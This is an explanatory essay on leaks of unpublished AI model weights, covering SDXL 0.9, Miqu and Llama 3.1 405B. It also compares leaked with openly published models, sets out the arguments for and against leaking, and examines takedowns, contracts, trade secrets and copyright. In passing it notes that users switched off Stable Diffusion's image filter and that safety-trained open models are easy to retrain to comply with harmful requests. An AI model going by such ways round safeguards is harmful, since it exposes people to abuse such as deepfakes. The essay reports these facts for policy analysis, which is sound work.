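Stability AI had a second leak less than a year after its first. On 22 June 2023 it announced SDXL 0.9, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and invited researchers to apply on Hugging Face for the weights, under a non-commercial research licence. By early July copies were circulating outside the approved group. The company released the finished version, SDXL 1.0, to the public about three weeks later, on 26 July. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the uploader in either leak.

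The leaked files were a test version that Stability AI meant to improve before publishing. People who waited got a better model and permission to use it commercially. That may be why the company relied on an application form again, even though the same arrangement had already failed. Outside researchers could find faults in the model before its release. A leak reduced Stability AI's control over the timing, but the company had always planned to publish the model.

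### Miqu

Mistral, a Paris company known for publishing its models openly, gave a few selected customers early access to an unpublished model. VentureBeat reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded files named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them on 4chan.

Users soon suspected that the model was Mistral's. According to its Hugging Face page, it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. A prompt format is the pattern of markers that shows a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. Developers choose their own formats, and a model usually works best with the one it was trained on. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

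The model also performed surprisingly well for one from an unknown uploader. On EQ-Bench, which tests how well models understand emotions, it scored close to the leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in some tests it beat Mistral Medium, the strongest model Mistral then offered customers.

None of this proved that the model came from Mistral, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. Even people who were convinced of its origin disagreed about how it had become public. Mistral had a habit of releasing models as torrents with hardly any explanation, so some suspected that it had staged the leak. Others guessed that an employee or a customer was responsible.

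About three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, which Meta had published, as soon as it could use its whole computing cluster, to start working with customers quickly. The main stage of training had finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

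Mensch had reasons to play down the leak. Calling the model old reassured customers and investors that Mistral had lost little, and in the same post he said the company had made good progress since. He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", although only a few customers were supposed to have it. On the other hand, he admitted that a Mistral customer had failed to control its own staff, which reflected badly on Mistral. His statement is the best available evidence about the source of any of these leaks, but nobody outside Mistral has been able to check it.

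He did not make clear who had quantised the model. A commenter on Hugging Face wrote that Mistral had given its partners only a quantised version. If so, the precaution partly worked, since the original weights stayed private. Users converted the leaked files back to a 16-bit format, but this could not restore the precision that quantisation had removed. However, quantisation also made the model much easier to upload and let more people run it at home, because a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits and about 35 GB at 4 bits.

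Mensch responded by submitting a pull request on Miqu Dev's page, titled *Might consider attribution*, which asked the leaker to credit Mistral. Mistral does not appear to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. One reader called it the funniest pull request ever, and another asked Mensch to publish the whole model since it had already leaked. That request angered a commenter who considered the model stolen. The commenter wrote that Mistral could have had it removed and possibly sued, and that people who responded to its tolerance by demanding more were why others stopped contributing to open software.

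Mistral's mild response made some sense. People had already copied the files, and a legal fight with the enthusiasts who admired its open models might have cost the company more than an old model was worth to it. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than a month later. But the leaked model was still valuable to other people. Labonne described it as one of the best open models available, if not the best. Anyone at another customer who was tempted to leak a model would have seen the chief executive joke about the leak, but would have seen no penalty.

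Mistral may have taken action in private. It has apparently named neither the customer nor the employee, and the terms the customer agreed to are not public. The date the customer received the model is also unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the customer had it before the leak.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta openly published Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. A day earlier, a copy had reportedly appeared on Hugging Face and then on 4chan. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from the day of the release, puts the size of the leaked copy at almost 820 GB. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) puts the size of a torrent of the model at 763.84G and adds that the copy on Hugging Face had disappeared.

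The two sizes agree if the second is in gibibytes, units of about 1.074 billion bytes that many download programs use:

763.84 × 1.074 = 820 GB

A complete 16-bit copy of the weights should take 405 billion × 2 bytes, or 810 GB, so the file was about the right size, with a little left over for other material. The matching size makes a hoax less likely but doesn't prove that the contents were genuine. The file was probably real, but neither report confirms this or mentions anyone comparing it with Meta's official weights, which became possible the next day.

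The source of this leak is harder to identify. Several companies probably had the weights before 23 July. On that day Meta announced that 25 partner companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Dell, would offer the model through their cloud platforms, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. They would have needed time to install and test it, and someone at one of them could have leaked the weights, as the employee of Mistral's customer had done with Miqu.

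The evidence that a partner leaked the weights is thin. Wallstreetcn reports that the model's test results also leaked, and traces them to a GitHub page belonging to Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, but a partner that publishes test scores too early has not necessarily leaked the weights. GenAI360 describes the exposure on Hugging Face as accidental, but puts the word in inverted commas, which may be sarcasm. If Meta had opened a private page too soon, the mistake would have been Meta's rather than a partner's.

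Wallstreetcn also raises the possibility that Meta leaked the model on purpose, citing the first LLaMA as a precedent. But there is no good evidence that Meta leaked LLaMA deliberately, and it is hard to see what the company would gain from leaking the new model a day early. Neither report identifies a recipient as the source or quotes Meta on the leak, so the Llama 3.1 405B case should not count as a confirmed leak by a recipient.

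The early copy can't have made much difference. At the 14 megabytes per second that Wallstreetcn reports, downloading 820 GB takes about 16 hours, so many people who started the night before would have finished around when Meta published the model. Few of them could have run it, because even at 5 bits per weight the model takes up about 253 GB, more than ten 24 GB consumer graphics cards can hold.

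### 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no confirmed case of a recipient leaking weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest event is the April 2026 leak of access to Anthropic's Mythos model, in which a group got in partly through a contractor's access. Fortune reports that the group also guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practice that another group had leaked earlier. The reports describe people using the model but do not mention anyone copying its weights.

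This doesn't show that recipients have become more trustworthy. Developers may be sharing fewer unpublished weights, and a model that its developer publishes immediately cannot leak. Some recipients may also have passed on copies privately. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it, but one copy given to a competitor could hurt a developer more than a public torrent of last year's model.

### Comparing the cases

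| Model | Who had the weights | Time from restricted access to leak | Where the files appeared | Open publication | Source of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Approved researchers and the organisations that built it | 7 days, if the date of 17 August is right | 4chan | 5 days later, on the same assumption | Unknown |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | 6 or 7 days | 4chan | None; its successor, Llama 2, followed in July 2023 | Probably an approved applicant |
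| SDXL 0.9 | Approved researchers | About 2 weeks | Various online copies | About 3 weeks later, as SDXL 1.0 | Unknown |
| Miqu | A few customers of Mistral | Unknown | Hugging Face, then 4chan | None | A customer's employee, according to Mistral |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and probably its cloud partners | Unknown | Hugging Face, then 4chan | 1 day later | Unknown, possibly an accident |

Leaking a model took little time or money. Uploading all four LLaMA models once takes a little over five hours at 100 megabits per second, and the people who download a torrent then help distribute it. Hugging Face hosted Miqu for free. None of the developers appears to have sued a leaker or named one publicly.

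The leakers also hid their names, which is easy on 4chan because people can post there without an account. But the developers may know more about the people responsible than they have told the public. Llamanon left a personal download link in the torrent, and Mistral knew within about three days that the Miqu files had come from a customer's employee.

Stability AI and Meta published three of the five models, or finished versions of them, within about three weeks of the leak, and Mistral's Miqu was already out of date. Meta had announced no plan to publish the fifth, LLaMA, so the leak took away a choice about publication that the company had meant to keep.

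Part of the pattern comes from the way developers work. They often give outsiders the weights shortly before a release, so that is when the weights can leak. But a coming release may also change how recipients judge the harm. In the mathematical model by Bostrom and colleagues, a holder wrongly favoured publication 16% of the time when its true value was −1. If the developer is about to publish anyway, an early leak does much less harm, so the true value might be only −0.1. An error of more than +0.1 is then enough, and it happens 46% of the time. For five holders, the chance that at least one favours publication is:

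1 − 0.54^5 = 95%

For a value of −1, the figure was 58%. If recipients reason this way, leaks will be most common where they do the least damage. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a model that its developer considered dangerous and never meant to publish. Recipients would have a stronger reason to keep such a model private, and the developer would presumably choose them more carefully, but the recipients would have to keep the secret for years instead of weeks.

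The number of recipients only partly explains which models leaked. LLaMA went to many people and leaked within a week or so, while GPT-2 went to four organisations at most and did not leak. But Mistral gave its model to only "a few selected customers", and it still leaked. Each customer was a company, and Mistral probably had little say in which employees could open the file.

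## How a leaked model differs from an openly published one

Leaking a model doesn't change what it can do. If the early copy of Llama 3.1 405B was genuine, people who downloaded it on 22 July 2024 got the same 405 billion weights that Meta released the next day. With the same software and settings, both copies would give every possible next word the same score.

A developer can't take back copies of a model, whether it was leaked or openly published. Runway, one of the organisations behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 and later took the page down. ZXC172 has made the model available again as *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*.

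A leaked model differs from an openly published one in how it became public and on what terms. LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and Llama 2, which Meta published that July, make a good comparison because they came from the same company less than five months apart.

| | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it became public | A torrent on 4chan, 2 or 3 March 2023 | Meta's own release, 18 July 2023 |
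| Largest version | 65 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
| Training text for that version | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Chat version trained to refuse harmful requests | No | Yes |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta |

### Who decided, and on what terms

Meta decided to publish Llama 2 after running its own tests and spending months watching what outsiders did with the first model. The anonymous "llamanon" decided to make LLaMA's weights public, and could read Meta's published paper but presumably not its internal discussions. A company with better information can still decide badly, particularly when it stands to gain from publishing.

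People who downloaded Llama 2 got a licence to build products on the model, but they had to follow a list of prohibited uses and could not use its output to train other language models. Someone who took LLaMA from the torrent had no permission from Meta and had agreed to no terms. The lack of a licence mattered most to law-abiding users, since a fraudster would have ignored the list of prohibited uses anyway. A company could hardly build a product on a model it had no right to use.

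A licence also lets other companies host a model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many others that host Llama models for their customers, and none of them is likely to offer a leaked model openly. But open publication does not guarantee everyone a licence. Meta does not license the Llama 3.2 models that handle images to companies and individuals based in the European Union, although anyone there can find the files.

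Meta tested both LLaMA and Llama 2 for safety, but did more with Llama 2. Before sharing LLaMA, it tested the model for bias, toxic language and false statements, and published the results. It also warned against building applications on the model without further risk assessment. For Llama 2, it trained a chat version to refuse harmful requests and had more than 350 people try to make it produce harmful output. This made ordinary users less likely to get something dangerous or offensive by accident. It did much less to stop deliberate misuse, since Meta also published a version without the refusal training. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

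### Trust, fixes and responsibility

Someone who downloads Llama 2 from Meta knows where the file came from, while a torrent user has to trust a stranger. This was risky in 2023 because developers mostly saved weights in a format that could also contain commands that a computer might run as soon as it opened the file. In LLaMA's case, a researcher named Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and told The Verge that they matched, but most users had to trust his account.

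Developers repair published models mainly by releasing new versions. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 about three months after the first public release, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, describes how the new version made images of celebrities and sexual content harder to produce. The old versions still worked. A month before the 2.0 release, a commenter on Hugging Face had predicted that such restrictions would only lead fewer people to upgrade. A fix therefore protects only people who want it, whether their old copy was leaked or published. But the publisher of an open model has a known page for posting corrections and a reason to write them. Mistral had little reason to keep repairing Miqu, which it had never meant the public to use.

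Responsibility for harm is hard to assign whether a model is leaked or openly published. Solaiman calls accountability unclear for generative AI in general, and cites a survey in which about half of researchers in language processing thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of systems they had released. Llama 2's licence disclaimed nearly all liability, so a victim would struggle to get money from Meta. But Meta was publicly known to have released the model, so regulators, journalists and customers could demand an explanation. After the LLaMA leak, two US senators also asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before sharing the model, but nobody could question llamanon, who had leaked it.

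### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5

These distinctions assume agreement about who the developer is, which was missing for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and the edit history of RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) has entries from 20 October. Soon afterwards, julien-c announced on behalf of Hugging Face, in *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, that Stability AI wanted the model removed and considered it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face did not know what, if anything, the two companies had agreed. It marked the rights as disputed, left the files online while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

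Only Runway did so. Its chief executive replied that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, that the model had an open licence, and that no breach had occurred. He thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", which suggested that it was a sponsor rather than an owner. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion. One commenter guessed that Stability AI had feared bad publicity, and had either misunderstood the licence or confused the file with another model.

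Stability AI was in a weak position to call Runway an outsider, because its own launch announcement in August had named Esser and Rombach as the leaders of the work. Björn Ommer, the professor whose Munich group did the original research, recalls in PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) that, as far as he knew, Stability AI had not heard of the project when his group created it. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, answered that the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator on the first release. Both statements can be true, because Ommer was talking about the origin of the method and Mostaque about a later model that used it.

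Version 1.5 was a retrained version 1.2, which the developers had already published under a licence that let anyone modify and redistribute it. The licence allowed people to share modified versions but did not require them to, so someone who had separately promised to keep a modified version private would still break that promise by publishing it. Some commenters treated the licence as decisive, and one went too far in concluding that nobody could steal any model based on Stable Diffusion, including NovelAI's.

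If the companies owned version 1.5 jointly, the answer could depend on the country. In the United States, a joint owner of a copyright can normally license the work without asking the other owners, but must share the profits with them. British law requires the consent of all the owners, and German law generally requires joint authors to agree on publication. Runway was in New York, Stability AI in London and the university group in Munich. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all.

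Runway's release was probably not a leak, because a leak requires a recipient who accepted restrictions. Runway had helped to make the model, and no agreement restricting it has come to light. If the companies had privately agreed to wait, the release would be better described as a breach of contract between developers. Several commenters believed that Stability AI was holding version 1.5 back to make sexual images and deepfakes harder to produce, after Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had complained about the earlier version. If they were right, the release had an important effect in common with a leak, because the partner keenest to publish overruled the more cautious one. Bostrom and colleagues call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. Developers who share a model can avoid it by agreeing in writing, before training starts, on who may release the model.

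### Where the law draws the line

A leaked model does not qualify as open under the European Union's AI Act. The Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some duties, chiefly writing technical documentation, if they publish the models openly enough. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the weights, architecture and information about usage must be public, and a free and open-source licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemption does not apply if any of those rights is missing. The developer also must not charge for the model, and models that pose a systemic risk cannot qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

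A leak makes the weights public but grants no rights. If the leaker attached an open licence, it would have no effect, because the leaker has no rights to grant. Llama 2 would probably fail the Act's test as well, since its licence restricts very large companies and the use of its output. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by describing the licence as a "bespoke commercial license". So a developer can publish a model openly, in the ordinary sense, without satisfying the Act.

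Failing the test may have little effect on a leaker, because the Act's duties fall on whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. CADE reports that people who modify a model may take on these duties, particularly if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but uploading an unaltered file involves no further training. An anonymous leaker may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than a company that carefully publishes its own model.

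US export rules lead to nearly the opposite result. They do not apply to published technology or software, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a public website is one of the examples, and the definition does not say who must do the posting.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definition of published technology in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a commenter pointed out that the wording does not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The agency agreed, but replied that other laws cover such cases. Another commenter warned of intentional abuse. The agency nevertheless confirmed that published technology falls outside the regulations, and added that copyright is not one of the restrictions that keep technology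 from counting as published.

On that reading, weights on a public torrent could be "published" even while the developer is trying to remove them. The developer could argue that its non-publication agreement restricts further dissemination, but people who find the torrent have not signed it. This could have mattered under a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

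China's draft controls of October 2026 are less clear about whether leaked models are exempt. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers "and similar means". Both examples are normally deliberate acts by the technology's makers, which suggests that a leak would not count. But a leaked model is public in practice, and the announcement does not mention leaks. The ministry invited public comments on the draft until 15 November.

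The exemption could decide whether some very large models are restricted. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) explains that the draft restricts a model if it has at least 2 trillion weights, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 both exceed the size limit. The open version of Kimi K3 is exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because it is closed. If a recipient leaked ERNIE 5.0, its developer could not safely assume that the restrictions had ended.

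The draft also covers installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through an app, a website or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer that wants a foreign partner to test an unreleased model would therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep the weights in China.

### What people did with the leaked models

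Some of the March 2023 work credited to LLaMA's leak did not need it. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It quantised the weights to 4 bits, so the version with 7 billion weights took up about 3.5 GB. The program contained no weights, so users had to find their own. Meta was approving only some applicants, so many of the hobbyists who made the program popular must have had leaked copies.

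The Stanford researchers behind Alpaca appear to have had authorised access. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, retrained the smallest LLaMA on them, and spent less than $600 in total. They published the data and the method, so others could repeat the experiment while Stanford was still withholding the weights. Alpaca-LoRA was a version that people could train in hours on one consumer graphics card. By default, it loaded a copy of LLaMA that an outside account had uploaded to Hugging Face.

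The team behind Vicuna, mostly from American universities, had permission to use LLaMA and retrained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the difference between each new weight and the original. If a LLaMA weight was 0.120 and the retrained one was 0.131, they published 0.011. Users had to add these differences to their own copy of LLaMA, so in theory only approved researchers could use Vicuna. In practice, much of its audience relied on the leaked copy, which was available by torrent.

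The leak mainly let many more people join in several months early. By June other organisations had published capable models for commercial use, such as MPT-7B and Falcon, and Llama 2 followed in July. Some people credit the leak with persuading Meta to publish Llama 2. That is possible, but Meta itself pointed to the more than 100,000 people who had asked for access to LLaMA through the official form.

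The Stable Diffusion leak probably had even less effect, since the public release came within days. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* describes how quickly volunteers improved the model and made it easier to use, but those volunteers used the published version.

The best-documented harm also came from Stable Diffusion. 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked copy, according to the AI Incident Database, which lists the celebrities among those harmed. The leak let them start a few days before the public release, but most of the later abuse would have happened without it, because anyone could use the released model and people soon worked out how to switch off the filter meant to block such images. For LLaMA, there seems to be no well-documented case of serious harm that depended on the leaked copy.

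### The arguments for and against leaking

People who defend leaks can argue that a private company should not decide alone who may study an important technology. Solaiman points out that a few rich organisations influence how AI develops and how people talk about it, and that choosing who gets a model leaves the critical decisions with the developer. Meta's categories for LLaMA had no obvious place for an independent hobbyist, yet hobbyists made it run on laptops. A company also has an interest in choosing recipients who won't embarrass it. On this view, a leak lets critics examine a model without its owner's permission. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A defender of leaks would extend that argument to models whose developers refuse to publish them.

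Opponents can reply that a leak spreads less power than it seems to. The developer keeps its staff, data and computing power, and can train a better model next year. Rival companies and governments with large data centres can also use a big leaked model more fully than a hobbyist can. This argument is weaker for small models, which people can run on their own laptops with software such as llama.cpp.

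The public record so far gives little support to the argument that leaks will make developers stop sharing weights with researchers. Stability AI used an application form again after its first leak, and Meta moved from restricted release to open publication and still publishes some models. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. But the public record would not show whether a developer had quietly decided against sharing a model.

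The main argument against leaking is that publishing weights is permanent, so whoever does it should have to explain the decision and face the consequences if it goes badly, and a leaker usually avoids both. The leaker may also not know why the developer held the model back, and the people the release could harm have no say in it.

Defenders reply that developers aren't very accountable either, since they write their own licences, disclaim liability and answer mainly to their shareholders. Much of this is true, but governments can make a known company more accountable by imposing duties on it, which they can't do to someone they can't identify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for example, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe, even if they are open-source.

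The argument about responsibility is the stronger one. Meta could have brought about nearly all the benefits of the LLaMA leak by publishing the model itself, so those benefits support open publication much better than they support leaking. The hardest case for this view is a developer that hides evidence of danger, or uses a model to gain power over other people. A recipient who discovers this may be right to break a promise of secrecy, but can usually expose the wrongdoing by giving documents or test results to a regulator or a journalist. Publishing the weights as well would give everyone the dangerous model.

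The public dispute over open weights in 2026 is about what developers should publish. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, published by the Chinese company Z.ai, created a serious risk of cyberattacks. Z.ai can answer that criticism or hold back its next model, whereas an anonymous leaker has no reputation to defend and probably no next model to hold back.

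*Media Monitor* also reports that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If that continues, leaking a leading closed model would give the public capabilities it would probably get within a year anyway. Most researchers could wait that long. But if the model is good at breaking into computers, defenders need those months to repair their software, and a leak would deprive them of that time.

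## What takedowns and the law can do after a leak

Mistral responded to the Miqu leak by asking for credit, whereas Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA after it leaked. Developers usually try takedown requests first, because they take little effort and don't require knowing who the leaker is. Their effect depends on where the copies have spread by then.

### Where the copies go

llamanon's 4chan post contained only a torrent link to LLaMA's weights, not the weights themselves. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), the post released the models with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, the smallest and the largest. Removing the post within minutes might have kept most readers from seeing the link, but people soon copied it elsewhere.

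A torrent link needs to contain only a hash, a short code calculated from the files. Torrent programs use the hash to find people who have the files and to check that every part has arrived intact. A torrent has no central server, so the developer has nobody to send a takedown notice to. The torrent stops working only when the people still online no longer have all the parts between them. Sharers can see one another's internet addresses, and film companies have gone to court to get internet providers to name the people behind such addresses. An AI developer could try that too, but it would need a valid copyright and would mostly be suing hobbyists.

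Direct downloads are easier to stop. Meta shut off its own exposed link within two hours, and Presser's copy depended on Cloudflare, which could have disabled it. Removal also works fairly well on large sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where one decision by the host can affect hundreds of pages.

Converted versions are harder to find than exact copies. Quantising LLaMA changes the contents of the file, so a host that searches for exact duplicates will miss the quantised version. Somebody has to look for telltale names and descriptions, or run the file and see how it behaves. Takedown notices cannot remove copies on private drives.

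The arithmetic that made leaks likely also makes complete removal unlikely. Suppose that 50 sites host a leaked model and each removes it with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A surviving copy on an obscure site will attract far fewer people than a page on Hugging Face, though.

Some people are building torrent archives that would survive takedowns. Two from 2026, Pirate Face and LibreAGI, present themselves as archives of open models. That aim is reasonable, since publishers do withdraw open models, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But torrents would also keep a leaked model in circulation after every large host had deleted it.

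### Meta's notices of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, 18 days after llamanon's post, a company called OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf. In it, Meta (2023) claimed to own the rights in LLaMA and demanded that GitHub remove llama-dl, Presser's download script. GitHub users had made many copies of the script, and Meta alleged that all or most of them also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

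Those 403 repositories held a short script that downloaded LLaMA's weights from Presser's storage at Cloudflare, not the weights themselves. The notice did not mention that storage. Removing the repositories took away a convenient way to get the model, but people who already had the script could keep using it for as long as the storage worked.

Meta relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A host that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected against claims for damages over its users' infringement, so most hosts remove the material before any dispute is settled. If the user replies with a counter-notice, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court.

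Presser's side used this procedure. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reports that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored the material, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. No judge considered whether the argument was right, but the case shows that a takedown can be temporary when the developer doesn't want to test its claim in court.

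A user who sends a counter-notice must give their name and address and accept the authority of a US court. Presser had announced his download under his own name, but llamanon could hardly have sent a counter-notice without giving up anonymity.

The outcome at Hugging Face is less clear. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions that users had posted the model both there and on GitHub, and that Meta filed takedown requests. At least one converted copy stayed on Hugging Face for years, with a note telling visitors to use it only if Meta had already granted them access. The torrent also remained available.

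The eighteen days before the notice arrived were long enough for Gerganov to release llama.cpp and Stanford to announce Alpaca. The notices may still have been worth sending, because they put on record that Meta had not consented to the distribution. That gave a clear warning to any company considering building a product on the leaked weights.

Takedown demands work best against people who can be found and have something to lose. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project about modified versions of its openly licensed Llama models. The project removed them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

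Hosts may also become slower to comply, though GitHub removed a record 47,228 projects under the DMCA in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The Supreme Court's ruling in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music, gives platforms more room to refuse takedown demands and side with the developers who posted the code. A host that doubts whether anyone can own model weights now risks less by leaving them online.

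### Suing for breach of contract

There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit or criminal charge against a recipient for leaking model weights. Developers may have settled cases privately, or may have chosen not to sue because a lawsuit would reveal that they chose their partners badly. Without a public case, nobody knows how a court would treat such a leak, so the law has to be inferred from cases about other kinds of secrets.

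The developer's most direct route is to sue the recipient for breach of contract. It must first identify whose copy leaked, which a fingerprint in the file could show. It then has to prove that the recipient accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss. Acceptance should be easy to prove even if the recipient only clicked a button on a web form, because US courts usually treat such a click as binding if the user could see the terms.

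A developer that sues over a leak would find it hard to prove how much money it lost. Meta could not have claimed the cost of training LLaMA, because it still had the model and had been giving the weights to researchers for free. Mistral might have shown that some customers stopped paying once they could run Miqu on their own computers, but its chief executive had publicly called the model old, which could have weakened the claim. A contract can avoid this problem by setting in advance the sum owed for a breach. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it was meant only to punish.

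A court can also order someone not to publish the weights. Such an order is useful while a recipient is still threatening to upload them, but it achieves almost nothing once they have been online for an hour.

A contract doesn't bind a stranger who finds the weights on a torrent. In Miqu's case, Mistral presumably had a contract with its customer but not with the customer's employee who leaked the file. Mistral could have pursued the customer, but that would have meant suing a client over one employee's conduct. Someone who persuades a recipient to break a contract can be liable for interfering with it, but people who only download the leaked weights usually haven't done that.

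### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also covers some people who signed nothing. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines a trade secret in terms that closely follow the federal definition. Information qualifies if it has economic value "from not being generally known" and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Unpublished weights fit the first condition very well, because they are expensive to produce and competitors can't work them out from the outside.

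The second half depends on how the developer treated the recipients. A developer that picks four partners, forbids sharing and marks each copy has a strong case. Meta's case for LLaMA would have been weaker, since its licence contained no plain promise of secrecy and didn't require recipients to store the files securely. A defendant would also have questioned how secret the weights were after Meta had offered them to researchers all over the world.

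The developer must then prove misappropriation. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, this includes disclosing a secret in breach of a duty to protect it, and acquiring or using a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from such a breach. A rival company that downloaded the weights from llamanon's torrent on the first evening could therefore have been liable.

Publication gradually destroys this trade secret claim against everyone except the leaker. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, film and electronics companies tried to stop people from reposting a program that decrypted DVDs. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order against one website because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The court added that information can remain secret after it is posted if the posting is obscure or brief enough. A developer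 that gets a leaked model removed within hours, before many people notice, may therefore still have a secret to protect, but after 18 days and thousands of downloads it almost certainly doesn't.

The person who leaked the secret remains liable even though it is now public. The developer therefore has a large claim against one person, who may be anonymous and is unlikely to be able to pay it.

Federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. That protection would not cover posting a model on 4chan.

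### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

Copyright would be the most useful right if it applied to model weights, because it binds everybody, including strangers who download the file. The developer would have to prove only that it owned a protected work and that the other person copied or distributed it without permission. Meta had to claim copyright in its takedown notices because the DMCA procedure does not cover trade secrets or broken promises.

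American copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court decided in Feist v. Rural, a 1991 case about telephone directories, that hard work alone is not enough, so the millions a developer spends on training do not in themselves make the weights copyrightable. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a machine cannot be the author. That case concerned a picture, but it raises a problem for weights because a training program calculates them.

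Developers can reasonably reply that engineers choose the training text, design the architecture and adjust the process, and that copyright protects compiled software even though a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, writes the actual bytes. But the comparison is weak because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the output. No engineer decides that a particular weight should be 0.131 instead of 0.120, or could say what difference it makes. Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford, who examined the terms that AI companies attach to their models, concluded in 2024 that weights are largely not copyrightable. They also warned that federal copyright law may override contract terms that do little more than forbid copying. A confidentiality promise is probably safer, which is a reason to include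 one in the agreement.

No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights, and the answer might differ between countries. British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The European Union protects databases that took a substantial investment, but its highest court has limited this to investment in collecting existing material, which may exclude weights because training creates new numbers.

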